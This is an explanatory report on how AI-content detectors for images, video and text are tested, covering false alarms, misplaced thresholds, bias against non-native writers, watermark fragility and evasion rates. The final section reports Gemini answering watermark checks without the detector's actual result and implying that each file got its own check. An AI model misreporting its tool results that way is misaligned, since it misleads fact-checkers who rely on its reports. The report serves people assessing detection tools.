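Some video benchmarks contain irrelevant differences between genuine and fake files that a detector can exploit. *Where the Real Clips Came From* (Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined four benchmarks. In one, the real clips typically had 250 frames and the generated clips 16. Video files store some frames whole and others as changes from neighbouring frames, and software can count each type without decoding any pictures. A simple program that used only these counts separated real from generated clips with an AUC of 0.999. A detector could therefore score almost perfectly on this benchmark without learning anything about what generated video looks like. When the researchers re-encoded every clip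 in the same way, the AUC of a classifier built on the measurements of a published detector, ReStraV, fell from 0.85 to 0.60.

An error rate therefore belongs to a detector, a threshold and a data set together. Even the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, varies greatly with the data. These are four results for UnivFD, an image detector published in 2023:

| Test images | AUC of UnivFD |
|---|---|
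| Its designers' own test | 1.00 |
| GenImage, with fakes from eight generators | 0.80 |
| A 2026 detection contest | 0.60 |
| REALIS-Expert | 0.44 |

On REALIS-Expert it did worse than guessing, because it tended to give genuine images higher scores than fakes.

### False alarms on smartphone photographs

In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) measured how often detectors flag ordinary phone pictures. They searched a public collection of web images for files whose metadata named a smartphone, then removed about 100,000 screenshots, drawings, scans and other non-photographs, which left about 935,000 photographs. They ran eleven published detectors and their own variant of one of them, RIGID, on a sample of 9,115, except for one slow detector, which they ran on 738. Since every item in the sample is supposed to be genuine, the test can measure only false alarms.

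The two researchers first checked that they had installed the detectors correctly. Three detectors had detailed published results, and the researchers reproduced the main score of each to within 0.001. For the other published detectors, they could only compare their results with a headline figure. They then ran the detectors on 10,000 images from the contest, known as NTIRE, 64% of which were fakes from modern generators. Only five of the twelve detectors did better than chance, and the best had an AUC of 0.62.

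To measure false alarms, von Stryk and Keuper needed a threshold for each detector. They used the score at which its false alarm rate equals its miss rate, and they calculated it twice, once from fakes made by an older type of generator and once from the contest images. These are the results for the five detectors that beat chance:

| Detector | AUC on contest images | Phone photos flagged, threshold from older fakes | Phone photos flagged, threshold from contest images |
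|---|---|---|---|
| RIGID-DINOv3 | 0.62 | 97.7% | 63.3% |
| UnivFD | 0.60 | 0.2% | 39.1% |
| RIGID | 0.60 | 97.9% | 58.2% |
| AEROBLADE | 0.59 | 94.6% | 51.5% |
| CLIP-RB | 0.52 | 6.1% | 42.9% |

UnivFD flagged about 18 of the 9,115 real photographs as fake at one threshold and about 3,560 at the other, using the same scores. At the first threshold it caught almost none of the modern fakes, yet a vendor could truthfully advertise its false positive rate of 0.2%.

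The range of 39% to 63% is limited evidence of a problem specific to smartphones, because a detector that barely separates fakes from genuine images will have two high error rates when they are set equal. If UnivFD's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.60 implies a false alarm rate of about 43% on the contest's own genuine images, slightly worse than its 39.1% on phone photographs. RIGID-DINOv3, RIGID and AEROBLADE flagged more phone photographs than this calculation predicts, so phone photographs may be harder for them.

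A newsroom would want to know how many fakes a detector catches at a false alarm rate it can tolerate, not at the threshold where the two error rates are equal. With false alarms held to 5% on the contest images, UnivFD caught 10.3% of the fakes, and no detector caught more than 13.5%. The likelihood ratio of a flag was therefore at most 2.7, so a flag would raise a 1% chance that an image is fake to less than 3%.

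The labels depend on metadata, which people can copy or forge, and some of the photographs may have been edited. The phones are also old, with only 212 of the images with a known phone model coming from phones released in 2021 or later. Keuper had argued in an earlier paper that modern phones process pictures so heavily, partly with AI, that detectors would mistake the pictures for fakes. In these data, heavier processing went with more false alarms for two detectors and fewer for four, with no clear difference for the other six. Since the collection includes almost no images from current phones, the prediction remains largely untested.

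### Why AUC hides a misplaced threshold

A detector can rank items well and still perform badly in use. Suppose one gives five genuine photographs the scores 4, 5, 6, 7 and 20, and five fakes the scores 10, 15, 30, 40 and 52. The fake scores higher in 23 of the 25 possible pairings of a fake with a genuine photograph, so the AUC is 0.92. But at a threshold of 50, the detector catches only one fake. At a threshold of 8, it would catch all five and wrongly flag one genuine photograph.

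Now suppose a software update adds 47 points to every score. The items stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change, but at a threshold of 50 the detector flags all ten. A published AUC of 0.92 would be correct for both versions.

Gushchin and colleagues found something similar when they retrained a set of published detectors on their own training images and used the default threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, the detectors flagged 16% of genuine images as fake, but LASTED flagged less than 0.05%, while EFFORT flagged up to 59%. On REALIS-Expert, LASTED had an AUC of 0.81 but caught only 12% of the fakes, because it scored nearly all images, genuine and fake, below 0.5.

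Whether LASTED's threshold is misplaced depends on how the detector is used. A newsroom that relied on it to catch fakes would miss seven out of eight. But its flags have a likelihood ratio above 240, so even if only 1% of images were fake, at least 70% of its flags would be right. EFFORT's flags have a ratio of only about 1.4, yet it came second among the retrained detectors by F1, a common score that combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flags that are right. F1 can favour a detector that flags almost everything, because it does not count genuine images correctly cleared and the researchers calculated it as if half the images were fake.

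The detectors caught an average of 69% of the fakes in the ordinary test set but 45% in REALIS-Expert, while their average false alarm rate was 16% on both. The fakes in REALIS-Expert came mostly from newer generators, but the genuine images in both sets came from the same web collections and had passed the same filters. The matching false alarm rates are therefore weak evidence of how often the detectors would flag genuine images from other sources.

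### When genuine clips come from another collection

Cakiroglu and colleagues tested this directly with video. They used several published detectors and other programs to extract measurements from clips, then fitted a simple classifier to each program's measurements, so their results do not describe the detectors exactly as released. They set each classifier's threshold to flag 5% of the real clips in its own benchmark. They then applied each classifier, with the same threshold, to up to 500 real clips from each of six public collections.

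The table gives the share of real clips flagged in four of the collections. An asterisk marks clips from the classifier's own benchmark.

| Measurements used | Training benchmark | AIGVDBench | Kinetics-400 | DVF | MSR-VTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | GenVidBench | 17% | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| CLIP | AIGVDBench | 6%* | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| ReStraV | GenVidBench | 5% | 3% | 5% | 28% |
| ReStraV | AIGVDBench | 5%* | 10% | 12% | 90% |
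| WaveRep final scores | GenVidBench | 7% | 3% | 27% | 7% |
| WaveRep internal features | AIGVDBench | 5%* | 60% | 48% | 100% |

The researchers tried twelve combinations of measurements and training benchmark. In all but one, CLIP trained on AIGVDBench, the classifier flagged 15% or more of at least one other collection, compared with an intended rate of 5%.

The worst results had much to do with file formats. One of the benchmarks distributes the MSR-VTT clips at 3 frames per second, down from 25 to 30 in the originals. ReStraV reads 24 frames from each clip, and at the lower frame rate most of them are repeats. The DVF clips use an older video format. When the researchers converted them to the common H.264 format, the share flagged based on WaveRep's final scores fell from about a quarter to at most 6%. A messaging app that changes a genuine video's format or frame rate could likewise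 change the chance of a false alarm without changing what the video shows.

Format was only part of the explanation. The researchers also processed every collection in the same way before training, setting the thresholds and testing. WaveRep then flagged no more than 9% of any collection based on its final scores, but the classifier trained on AIGVDBench using WaveRep's internal features still flagged 29% of Kinetics-400.

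### Whether recalibration and retraining solve the problem

Developers can reply that nobody should use a threshold from someone else's data. A user can collect genuine items of the kind the detector will judge, score them, and choose a threshold that flags an acceptable share. Cakiroglu and colleagues tried this with half of the real clips from each new benchmark and measured the result on the other half. Average false alarm rates returned to between 4.1% and 6.8%. The cost in missed fakes varied greatly:

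| Measurements used | False alarms before | Fakes caught before | Fakes caught after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion data stored in the file | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| CLIP | 9% | 40% | 35% |
| ReStraV | 9% | 39% | 22% |
| WaveRep final scores | 5% | 95% | 93% |
| WaveRep internal features | 8% | 99% | 99% |

Recalibration restored the false alarm rate, as expected when both halves come from the same source, but it could not make a weak classifier strong. For ReStraV, the likelihood ratio of a flag was about 4 before and after recalibration, so the new threshold reduced correct and false flags almost in proportion. For WaveRep's internal features, the ratio rose from about 12 to about 20. WaveRep may have had an advantage, though, because its developers had trained it on two of the five generators in one of the benchmarks.

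In *Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Mu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built this kind of calibration into a detector. They trained the new parts of their system only on genuine images, so that it scores how far an image departs from them. They set the threshold at the 4,751st lowest score among 5,000 other genuine images, so that about 5% scored above it, and kept it fixed for all generators. In their own tests, the detector's average AUC over six benchmarks was 0.966, the highest of the methods they compared.

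This method is practical because setting the threshold requires no fakes. For a target false alarm rate r, the formula needs at least 1/r − 1 genuine images, which is 99 for a rate of 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer, it sets the threshold at infinity and the detector flags nothing. Checking that the rate holds takes more images than setting the threshold, as the 3/n rule shows.

The target rate also holds only if later genuine images resemble those used for calibration. A picture desk that calibrates on its photographers' original files cannot assume the same rate for readers' screenshots. It could calibrate separately for each type of file if it can tell them apart. Where fakes are rare, even a reliable 5% false-positive rate may be too high.

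Retraining can improve the ranking itself, though much less for heavily processed images. After retraining on REALIS images, UnivFD's AUC on REALIS-Expert rose from 0.44 to 0.82. On the distorted version it rose from 0.42 to 0.75, the best result of any retrained detector on those images. RINE, another detector, rose from 0.55 to 0.85 on the clean images but reached only 0.63 on the distorted ones.

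Retraining can also make a detector worse on other material. On an older benchmark called WildFake, it lowered UnivFD's AUC from 0.81 to 0.55 and EFFORT's from 0.90 to 0.49. Retraining also did not fix the thresholds. After retraining, LASTED flagged less than 0.05% of genuine images and EFFORT flagged up to 59%. A vendor that retrains a detector for a new generator therefore needs to reset the threshold and repeat the tests on older material.

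### Commercial and free tools

Most of the detectors so far are research programs, whereas an editor is more likely to use a commercial service or a free website. *VendorBench-100*, by university and college researchers in Portugal and India, compared five commercial services, seven general-purpose AI models and 24 free detectors on the same 100 images. All used a threshold of 0.5. These are the five commercial services and three of the other systems:

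| System | Type | AUC | Fakes caught (of 79) | Genuine images flagged (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | Commercial | 0.98 | 77 (no answer on one) | 3 |
| TruthScan | Commercial | 0.92 | 28 | 0 |
| Hive | Commercial | 0.90 | 24 | 0 |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 0.89 | 66 | 2 |
| Sightengine | Commercial | 0.70 | 20 | 0 |
| DRCT | Free | 0.87 | 28 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General-purpose model | 0.79 | 28 | 0 |
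| GLM-5.2 | General-purpose model | 0.47 | 71 | 21 |

TruthScan and Hive ranked the images slightly better than Reality Defender did, but caught fewer than half as many fakes at the common threshold. GLM-5.2 caught 71 fakes but flagged every genuine image as fake. On the whole, commercial services did better than free detectors, though DRCT had a higher AUC than any general-purpose model.

The test is too small to compare false alarm rates. With 21 genuine images, a service that flags none could have a true false alarm rate of about 14%, and Neural Defend's three false alarms are compatible with a rate between about 3% and 36%. Each system judged the images once. The researchers had to create Neural Defend's score by taking the highest value from its separate checks, which could have added false alarms.

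They conclude that only Neural Defend and Reality Defender could plausibly be trusted in deployment without human review. Their own figures don't support this conclusion where fakes are rare. If 1% of the items checked were fake, about 7% of Neural Defend's flags and 8% of Reality Defender's would be correct.

The percentages of fakes caught also apply only to this collection. The researchers chose the images for their difficulty, and 78 of the 100 were no more than 256 pixels on the longer side. Hive caught 30% of the fakes here, compared with 84% in Ali's test.

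At University College Dublin, Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, evaluated six free tools with the help of two investigators experienced in police image analysis. Three of the tools give a verdict. The other three only display traces such as uneven compression or duplicated areas, and an investigator decides what they mean. The two kinds of tool had different test images:

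| Tool | Test images | Fakes caught | Genuine images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensically | 63 fake, 37 genuine | 83% | 30% |
| FotoForensics | 63 fake, 37 genuine | 84% | 43% |
| InVID & WeVerify | 63 fake, 37 genuine | 87% | 62% |
| FaceOnLive | 90 fake, 60 genuine | 70% | 8% |
| Bitmind | 90 fake, 60 genuine | 52% | 8% |
| DecopyAI | 90 fake, 60 genuine | 48% | 7% |
| Investigator without tools | 90 fake, 60 genuine | 94% | 7% |

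The first three tools produced many more false alarms, but these errors reflect both the tool's output and the investigator's interpretation of it. Some of the genuine photographs in that set had also been edited. If a tool correctly detected this editing and the investigator called the photograph fake, the result counted as a false alarm.

The investigator without tools flagged about the same share of genuine images as the three classifiers but caught more fakes, which made the investigator far more accurate overall. Only one investigator took this test, however, and the studies of fingerprint and handwriting examiners found large differences between individuals. A less practised member of a newsroom might do much worse.

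When the investigator and a classifier agreed, they were right 97% of the time. When they disagreed, the investigator was right 83% to 89% of the time. The investigator had judged all the images before anyone ran the classifiers, so the software could not have influenced those judgments. However, 60% of the images were fake, and the 97% figure would change with a different mix of real and fake images.

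### Deliberate evasion and reworded text

Most of the fakes in these tests have not been disguised to evade a detector. Young and colleagues at Microsoft speculate that the best proprietary detectors may be about 95% accurate on fakes from known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. They cite research in which deliberate attacks reduced the share of fakes caught to below 70%, and in some cases below 30%. Microsoft's own experiments suggest that developers can limit some attacks by training a detector on examples of them, which cut one attack's success rate from 41% to 2%.

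The same report describes a paradox in which the mistakes of the best detectors may do the most harm, because people trust a detector more as it improves. A user who has learned to doubt a poor detector will look for other evidence, but may accept a wrong "genuine" verdict from a detector that is nearly always right.

Young and colleagues recommend making evasion harder by giving detectors only to trusted partners, limiting the number of queries and returning a verdict without a score. These are sensible protections against someone who would adjust a fake until it passes, but they would also prevent outsiders from running large tests and stop users from telling a strong flag from a borderline one. A possible compromise is for vendors to give independent testers wider access under contract.

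The report rates signed records of origin as more reliable, though Microsoft helped to found the coalition behind the C2PA standard and so has an interest in that conclusion. Microsoft's researchers supposed that a company had signed a file online, added a watermark and stored a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the content. They listed 60 combinations of results that a later check of these three signals could produce. Only 20 allowed a high-confidence verdict about the file's recorded origin. In all 20, the file exactly matched a valid signed record, which the checker found either attached to the file or through the watermark. Because these figures count possible outcomes, they don't mean that a third of files would pass. Most files online do not yet carry signed records.

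Watermarks in text are particularly fragile, because someone can change the words and keep the meaning. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, generated 30 watermarked texts with each of three methods and had a small AI model reword them. They kept only versions that stayed close to the original in meaning:

| Method | Texts detected before rewording | Reworded versions of those texts that lost detection |
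|---|---|---|
| KGW | 9 of 30 | 100 of 100 |
| Unigram | 5 of 30 | 41 of 41 |
| SynthID-Text, open-source version | 6 of 30 | 58 of 59 |

The 100 versions for KGW in the right-hand column came from at most nine original texts, and the 41 for Unigram from at most five, so they are much less informative than the same number of separate texts would be. Still, chance is unlikely to explain a similar result for three differently designed watermarks.

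The poor detection before rewording may be specific to this set-up. Tamim and Khan cite a larger study by other researchers in which SynthID-Text detected 99.8% of unaltered texts and 49.8% after moderate rewording. In their own test, the detector answered "uncertain" rather than "not watermarked" for all 24 unaltered SynthID texts that it failed to confirm, and they count these answers as misses. The test used an open-source version of the method, so it does not measure the error rate of Google's own service.

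False alarms were rare. The SynthID detector flagged 10 of 184 reworded texts that people had originally written (5.4%), while the other two detectors flagged none of 237. The rewording in this experiment was not designed to defeat a watermark, so a student who uses an ordinary rewriting tool for style could remove one unintentionally.

### What a benchmark leaves out

A benchmark cannot provide the base rate of fakes, because its makers decide how many to include. Fakes made up 79% of the images in *VendorBench-100*, 64% of the contest images, 60% of those used to test the Dublin classifiers and about 54% of REALIS-Expert. None of these figures describes what a newsroom or platform receives, so users have to estimate the base rate themselves.

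A benchmark also can't include generators that don't exist yet. In the Dublin test, FaceOnLive detected all 20 scenes made by one type of generator but none of the ten fakes from HeyGen, a commercial service that makes talking avatars. The other two classifiers also missed all ten. But new generators are not always harder to detect. In REALIS, detectors did about as well on some generators missing from their training as on those they had trained on, though most failed on one called Kandinsky 5. A detector's average result on known generators is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on the next one. Testers can learn something by holding back the newest generators during training, as Gushchin and colleagues did, but a detector still needs new tests when new generators appear.

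A third gap is the software around the detector. Von Stryk and Keuper found that CLIP-RB's score scale runs in the opposite direction from the others, and corrected for this before testing it. A programmer who overlooked this when adding the detector to a newsroom's system would reverse its verdicts. Bitmind gives a confidence score for its verdict, whereas FaceOnLive and DecopyAI give the probability that an image is fake. A score of 95 from Bitmind may therefore mean that the image is almost certainly genuine, and a reporter who uses several of these websites could easily misread it. Researchers usually correct such differences before they calculate an error rate, so the published figure excludes mistakes that others will make in handling the scores. Before relying on a new system, a newsroom can run a few files of known origin through it, from upload to final report, to check that the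 scores are interpreted correctly.

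## Checks on text detectors using writing that predates AI

Many colleges and publishers can use their own files to measure how often a detector will wrongly flag their applicants or authors, which a published benchmark can't show. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and before then few people had a tool that could write a passable essay. An essay from 2021 was therefore almost certainly written by a person, and a detector that flags it as AI-written is almost certainly wrong.

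### Six years of admissions essays

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, submitted from 2020 to 2025. Each applicant wrote at least five essays, mostly of 250 to 500 words. The 2022 deadline was 1 December, the day after ChatGPT's release, so the researchers treated the first three years of essays, from roughly 4,000 applicants, as human-written.

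They ran two commercial detectors. GPTZero labels a text "AI", "human" or "mixed" and states low, medium or high confidence. Pangram uses similar labels without a confidence level for the whole document. The false alarm rate depends on which of these answers count as a flag:

| Answers counted as a flag | Essays flagged (2020, 2021, 2022) | Applicants with at least one flag (2020, 2021, 2022) |
|---|---|---|
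| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.3% | 0.7%, 0.5%, 1.4% |
| GPTZero "AI", any confidence | 0.3%, 0.3%, 0.4% | 1.7%, 1.3%, 1.8% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.8%, 0.6%, 1.0% | 4.0%, 2.9%, 4.3% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.4%, 1.0%, 1.6% | 6.4%, 4.7%, 6.8% |
| Pangram "AI" | 0.0%, 0.1%, 0.1% | 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.5% |
| Pangram "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4%, 1.6%, 2.8% | 6.3%, 7.2%, 11.9% |

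Counting "mixed" labels and lower-confidence results as flags raised GPTZero's false alarm rate per essay roughly tenfold for 2020 and 2021, and about fivefold for 2022. A college might count them because this programme also prohibited partial use of AI. But among 1,000 honest applicants, GPTZero would wrongly flag about 8 under the strictest rule and about 60 under the loosest.

Every rule flagged a larger share of applicants in 2022 than in either earlier year. Chance could explain most of these differences, but it is unlikely to explain Pangram's rise from 7.2% to 11.9%. Some applicants may have used earlier AI writing tools, or ChatGPT on the day it was released, in which case some of the 2022 flags were correct. An institution that can spare the data would do better to end its archive a year or two before ChatGPT's release.

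The rates also apply only to cleaned text. The researchers converted the application files to text, then removed headers, essay questions and formatting marks. This changed the label on 1,015 essays (2.7%) across the six years, 865 of them from AI to non-AI. A college that uploads its files as they arrive may see more false alarms than the table shows.

### From one essay to one person

An applicant who submits five essays has five chances of a false alarm. If each essay has a false alarm rate r and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n essays is

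1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If each essay had an independent 1.4% chance of a false alarm, 6.8% of applicants with five essays would have at least one flagged. GPTZero's loosest rule flagged 6.4% of applicants in 2020, so false alarms fell on the same applicants only slightly more often than they would if errors were independent.

Over a degree, a student who writes 40 essays without AI would have about a 4% chance of at least one false alarm if the detector's false alarm rate is 0.1% per essay, and about a 43% chance if it is 1.4%. If errors cluster on particular writing styles, fewer students will receive a false alarm, but those who do will tend to receive several. A disciplinary panel might then wrongly treat the repeated alarms as confirmation that the student used AI.

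Readers need to know what unit a vendor's error rate refers to. According to Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?*, Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, gave a false positive rate of 4% for sentences. If errors were independent, a human-written essay of 30 sentences would have a 71% chance of containing at least one flagged sentence.

### Tests on published writing

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested detectors on 1,992 publicly available human texts from before 2020, including news articles, novels and reviews. Pangram made almost no errors on them. A research brief on the study, BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), reports that open-source detection wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution decide what false alarm rate it can tolerate, such as 0.5%, and then set each detector's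 threshold to meet it. By the 3/n rule, checking a 0.5% rate takes about 600 texts of the relevant kind with no errors. Their collection has only 100 restaurant reviews, which is too few to check that rate for restaurant reviews.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero raised no false alarms on 200 texts from before 2022. The research group Epoch AI tested the versions of these two commercial detectors and a third, Originality.ai, that were available in June 2026 on 495 old passages by 99 well-known writers. Pangram and GPTZero again raised no false alarms, and neither returned any "mixed" verdicts. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 passages, 16 of them fiction.

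These error-free results are hard to reconcile with those on the admissions essays unless the type of writing or the software version affects the error rate. Pangram's lowest rate of wrongly returning "AI" or "mixed" on the admissions essays was 1.4%. At that rate, it would have had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of making no such errors on Epoch AI's 495 passages, assuming the passages were independent. Applicants may write more like AI than well-known authors do, or the newer version may make fewer errors.

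A vendor may also have trained its detector on the same published passages, labelled as human, which would make the false alarm rate look too low. For detectors that flag predictable wording, the bias can go the other way. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist, explains in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) that text from a language model's training data is unusually predictable to that model. This may be why, in late 2022, a detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written a passage from Janelle Shane's 2019 book. An institution's private archive largely avoids both problems, unless someone has uploaded it to a vendor that keeps the files.

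### Writers using a second language

An average false alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of seven detectors on 91 practice essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of these essays as AI-written, compared with 5.2% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Of the TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

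Liang and colleagues attributed the gap to predictable wording, which many early detectors flagged as AI and which is more common among writers with a limited vocabulary. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average rate fell to 11.8%. When it simplified the American essays, their rate rose to 56.7%. These changes support the explanation, but the two groups also differed in age and task, so language may not explain the whole gap.

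Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, gave the same essays to Plagramme, a current commercial detector. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The best detector in 2023 had flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays, but 23.1% is still far too high to justify accusing anyone. Plagramme's scores barely correlated with how predictable the wording was, so something else must have caused these errors.

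Plagramme flagged 2% of Czech essays by non-native speakers and 1% of those by native schoolchildren, with 100 essays in each group. A detector that Al Ali and colleagues built at first seemed heavily biased against non-native speakers, flagging 48% of their essays and 28% of the native ones. But the native essays contained non-breaking spaces, an invisible formatting character. When the researchers replaced these with ordinary spaces, the detector flagged 58% of the native essays. Anyone who compares groups should therefore check that the groups' files have the same format.

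Another way to separate language from age and subject is to compare a text with an edited version of itself. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, obtained manuscripts by non-native writers from an English editing company where one of the researchers works, along with the versions its human editors produced. On 104,752 manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the false alarm rates of 13 public detectors ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%. Park and colleagues converted all scores to one scale and used a threshold of 0.5 for every detector, so the highest rates may be due more to a misplaced threshold than to the writing.

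Editing lowered the false alarm rate of one detector, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised that of another, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%. The edited texts had the same authors and content as the originals, so wording alone changed many verdicts. The study included no native writers and no commercial detectors, so it doesn't measure the gap that Liang and colleagues reported.

Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false alarm rate for international applicants or for those who took an English test. That is reassuring for this programme, but only about 30 applicants received a false alarm under GPTZero's strictest rule, too few to rule out a moderate difference. Schnell also cites a study of essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test, in which researchers built detectors for that test and found no disadvantage for non-native writers. The 2023 result therefore does not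 hold for every detector, but a detector that shows no such disadvantage in one setting could still show one in another.

An institution can calculate separate error rates for its own groups if it defines them well and has a large enough sample from each. In *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, Du and Koga (2025) criticise a study of journal letters for using a US affiliation as a sign of native English, since many people at American institutions grew up elsewhere.

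### Misses and changes in human writing

Essays that predate AI contain no AI writing, so they can't be used to measure how much of it a detector misses. Later essays can't either, because nobody knows which applicants used AI. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 later essays each. The officers achieved an AUC of 0.70 measured against GPTZero's labels, so any AI-written essay that GPTZero had missed counted as human.

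Measuring how often detectors miss AI text requires AI text generated for the test. Epoch AI had three models write 297 passages from short prompts, and none of the three detectors it tested missed more than two. When the models imitated a particular author's style, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Each missed about a quarter or more of the scientific writing in this second test.

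The archive also cannot show whether changes in human writing have altered the false alarm rate. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) compared 306 abstracts of academic papers from 2013–15 with 336 from 2023–25. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the older ones, but Pangram flagged 14.9% of the newer ones and GPTZero 8.9%. Karr and colleagues do not call these false alarms, because the abstracts' authors may have used AI. Pangram flagged 2.1% of the recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of those in theology. The researchers take this as a sign that detectors treat disciplines unevenly, but greater use of AI in theology would produce the same pattern, and neither detector flagged any older theology abstracts.

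How much such a change matters depends partly on how common AI writing has become. In 2025, GPTZero's strictest rule flagged 56.1% of applicants to the public policy programme. If it still wrongly flagged 0.8% of honest applicants, its average in the earlier years, nearly all honest applicants would be among the 43.9% it did not flag, so they could make up at most about 44% of the total. False alarms would then affect at most 0.35% of all applicants, or less than 1% of those flagged. If changes in human writing had raised the false-alarm rate to 8%, up to 7% of the flagged applicants could be honest.

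A college could measure the current false alarm rate directly by running the detector on new essays written under supervision without AI. Essays written in an exam room may differ from those polished at home, but a large rise in false alarms would be a reason to stop relying on the rate measured on writing that predates AI.

### When a flag leads to an accusation

NPR describes a ghostwriter, Sally McGraw, who submitted a writing sample to a prospective client and learned that several detectors had flagged it. McGraw says she wrote it without AI and believes she lost the job because of the result. The client confirmed using the detectors but told NPR that the decision was based on experience and fit. Outsiders can't establish who wrote the sample, so this isn't a confirmed false alarm. Agreement among several detectors adds little evidence of AI use if they all react to the same features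 of a writer's style.

McGraw now avoids certain words and em dashes, and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping the writing will look human. If many writers do this, human prose will become less like the archived writing that testers use to measure false alarms.

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, said in May 2026 that detectors had created an atmosphere "reminiscent of witch hunts". Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, does not screen manuscripts with detectors but thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. He advises editors who are suspicious of a submission to reject it without accusing its author. This protects the writer's reputation, though an honest writer still loses the sale and may never learn why.

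### Archives of photographs, recordings and records

The same method could work for other verifiers. A newspaper could test an image detector on photographs from before AI could generate convincing pictures, a bank could test a voice detector on old customer calls, and a company could test a detector on old invoices. The cut-off date depends on the medium. A printed newspaper or a dated backup is better evidence of an item's age than the file's own metadata.

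An early date shows that AI did not make an item, but the item could still be fake. People edited photographs and forged invoices long before 2022. If the verifier's task is to detect any kind of fake, the archive should include only items with an origin recorded at the time, such as pictures by the newspaper's own photographers. As with planted items, the testers should send the files through the same route as new submissions.

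Because cameras and file formats change, an old photograph also differs from a new one more than an essay from 2021 differs from one written today. A false alarm rate measured on a 2012 archive could therefore be too high or too low for today's pictures, as with the old smartphone photographs in the previous section. A newspaper could check this by running the detector on 3,000 archive photographs and on 300 that its staff have just taken with current phones. If the detector flags none of the 3,000 but 15 of the 300, the archive's rate is too low for new pictures, and the newspaper needs a larger set of recent ones.

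## Reported cases of wrong verdicts

Tests with archives and planted files measure errors the testers already have in mind. Users of verifiers also run into errors that nobody was testing for, and news outlets report some of them. The most useful reports trace the error to a cause, which is often outside the detector.

### Faults in the software around a detector

In 2026, staff at Lead Stories asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether a video carried a SynthID watermark. Gemini reported one in an early chat and none in later chats, although the file was the same. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, describes the test that exposed the pattern. Schenk had Gemini make a picture of a robot and animate it, then took a photograph and a short video of a person with a phone. In each of four new chats, Schenk uploaded one file, asked about a watermark, uploaded a file of the opposite kind and repeated the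 question:

| First file in the chat | Second file | Gemini's answer about the second file |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | AI image | No watermark (miss) |
| AI image | Real photograph | Watermark (false alarm) |
| AI video | Real video | Watermark (false alarm) |
| Real video | AI video | No watermark (miss) |

The second answer repeated the first every time. A graphic showed Gemini contacting a detection tool for each answer, so users had good reason to believe that each file got its own check. The fault also carried over from images to video. Schenk suspected that Gemini mixed up the results somewhere between calling the detector and writing the reply, and advised users to start a new chat for each file. On 16 July 2026, Google told Lead Stories that it had released a fix worldwide, and the site's tests appeared to confirm this.

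A large benchmark could easily have missed this fault. Suppose the watermark detector makes no errors, and a tester puts 100 watermarked images into one chat and 100 real photographs into another. Gemini gets the first file in each chat right and repeats the answer, so it scores 200 out of 200. It also scores 200 if the tester opens a new chat for every file. If the tester shuffles all 200 files into a single chat, the score drops to 100. A fact-checker who compares several pictures in one chat is using Gemini as in this last test.

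The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide if Its Own AI Made Doctored* (2026) reports contradictory answers that are harder to explain. In January 2026 the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, posted an image of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong looking composed during her arrest. Less than an hour later, the White House posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong in tears. Reporters gave Gemini the White House image, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's version. Gemini cited SynthID and answered that Google's AI had probably generated or modified the first two, and that the third appeared to be the original.

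The Intercept published a story based partly on that answer. Google then said it could not reproduce the result, so the reporters asked Gemini again. This time it did not mention SynthID and called the White House image "an authentic photograph". Less than an hour later, in a third test, it cited SynthID again and answered that Google's AI had not made the image.

The second answer was certainly wrong. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was at the arrest, said she had not cried, and the White House did not dispute that someone had doctored the picture. Gemini also described her as "stoic", which fits Noem's photograph but not the one the reporters had asked about. Gemini seems to have answered without the detector's result, and perhaps about the wrong picture.

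Either the first answer reported a watermark that wasn't there, or the third missed one that was. Outsiders couldn't easily find out which, and Google gave The Intercept no explanation. The fault Schenk later found can't account for the first answer, because Gemini gave different verdicts on files it had received together.

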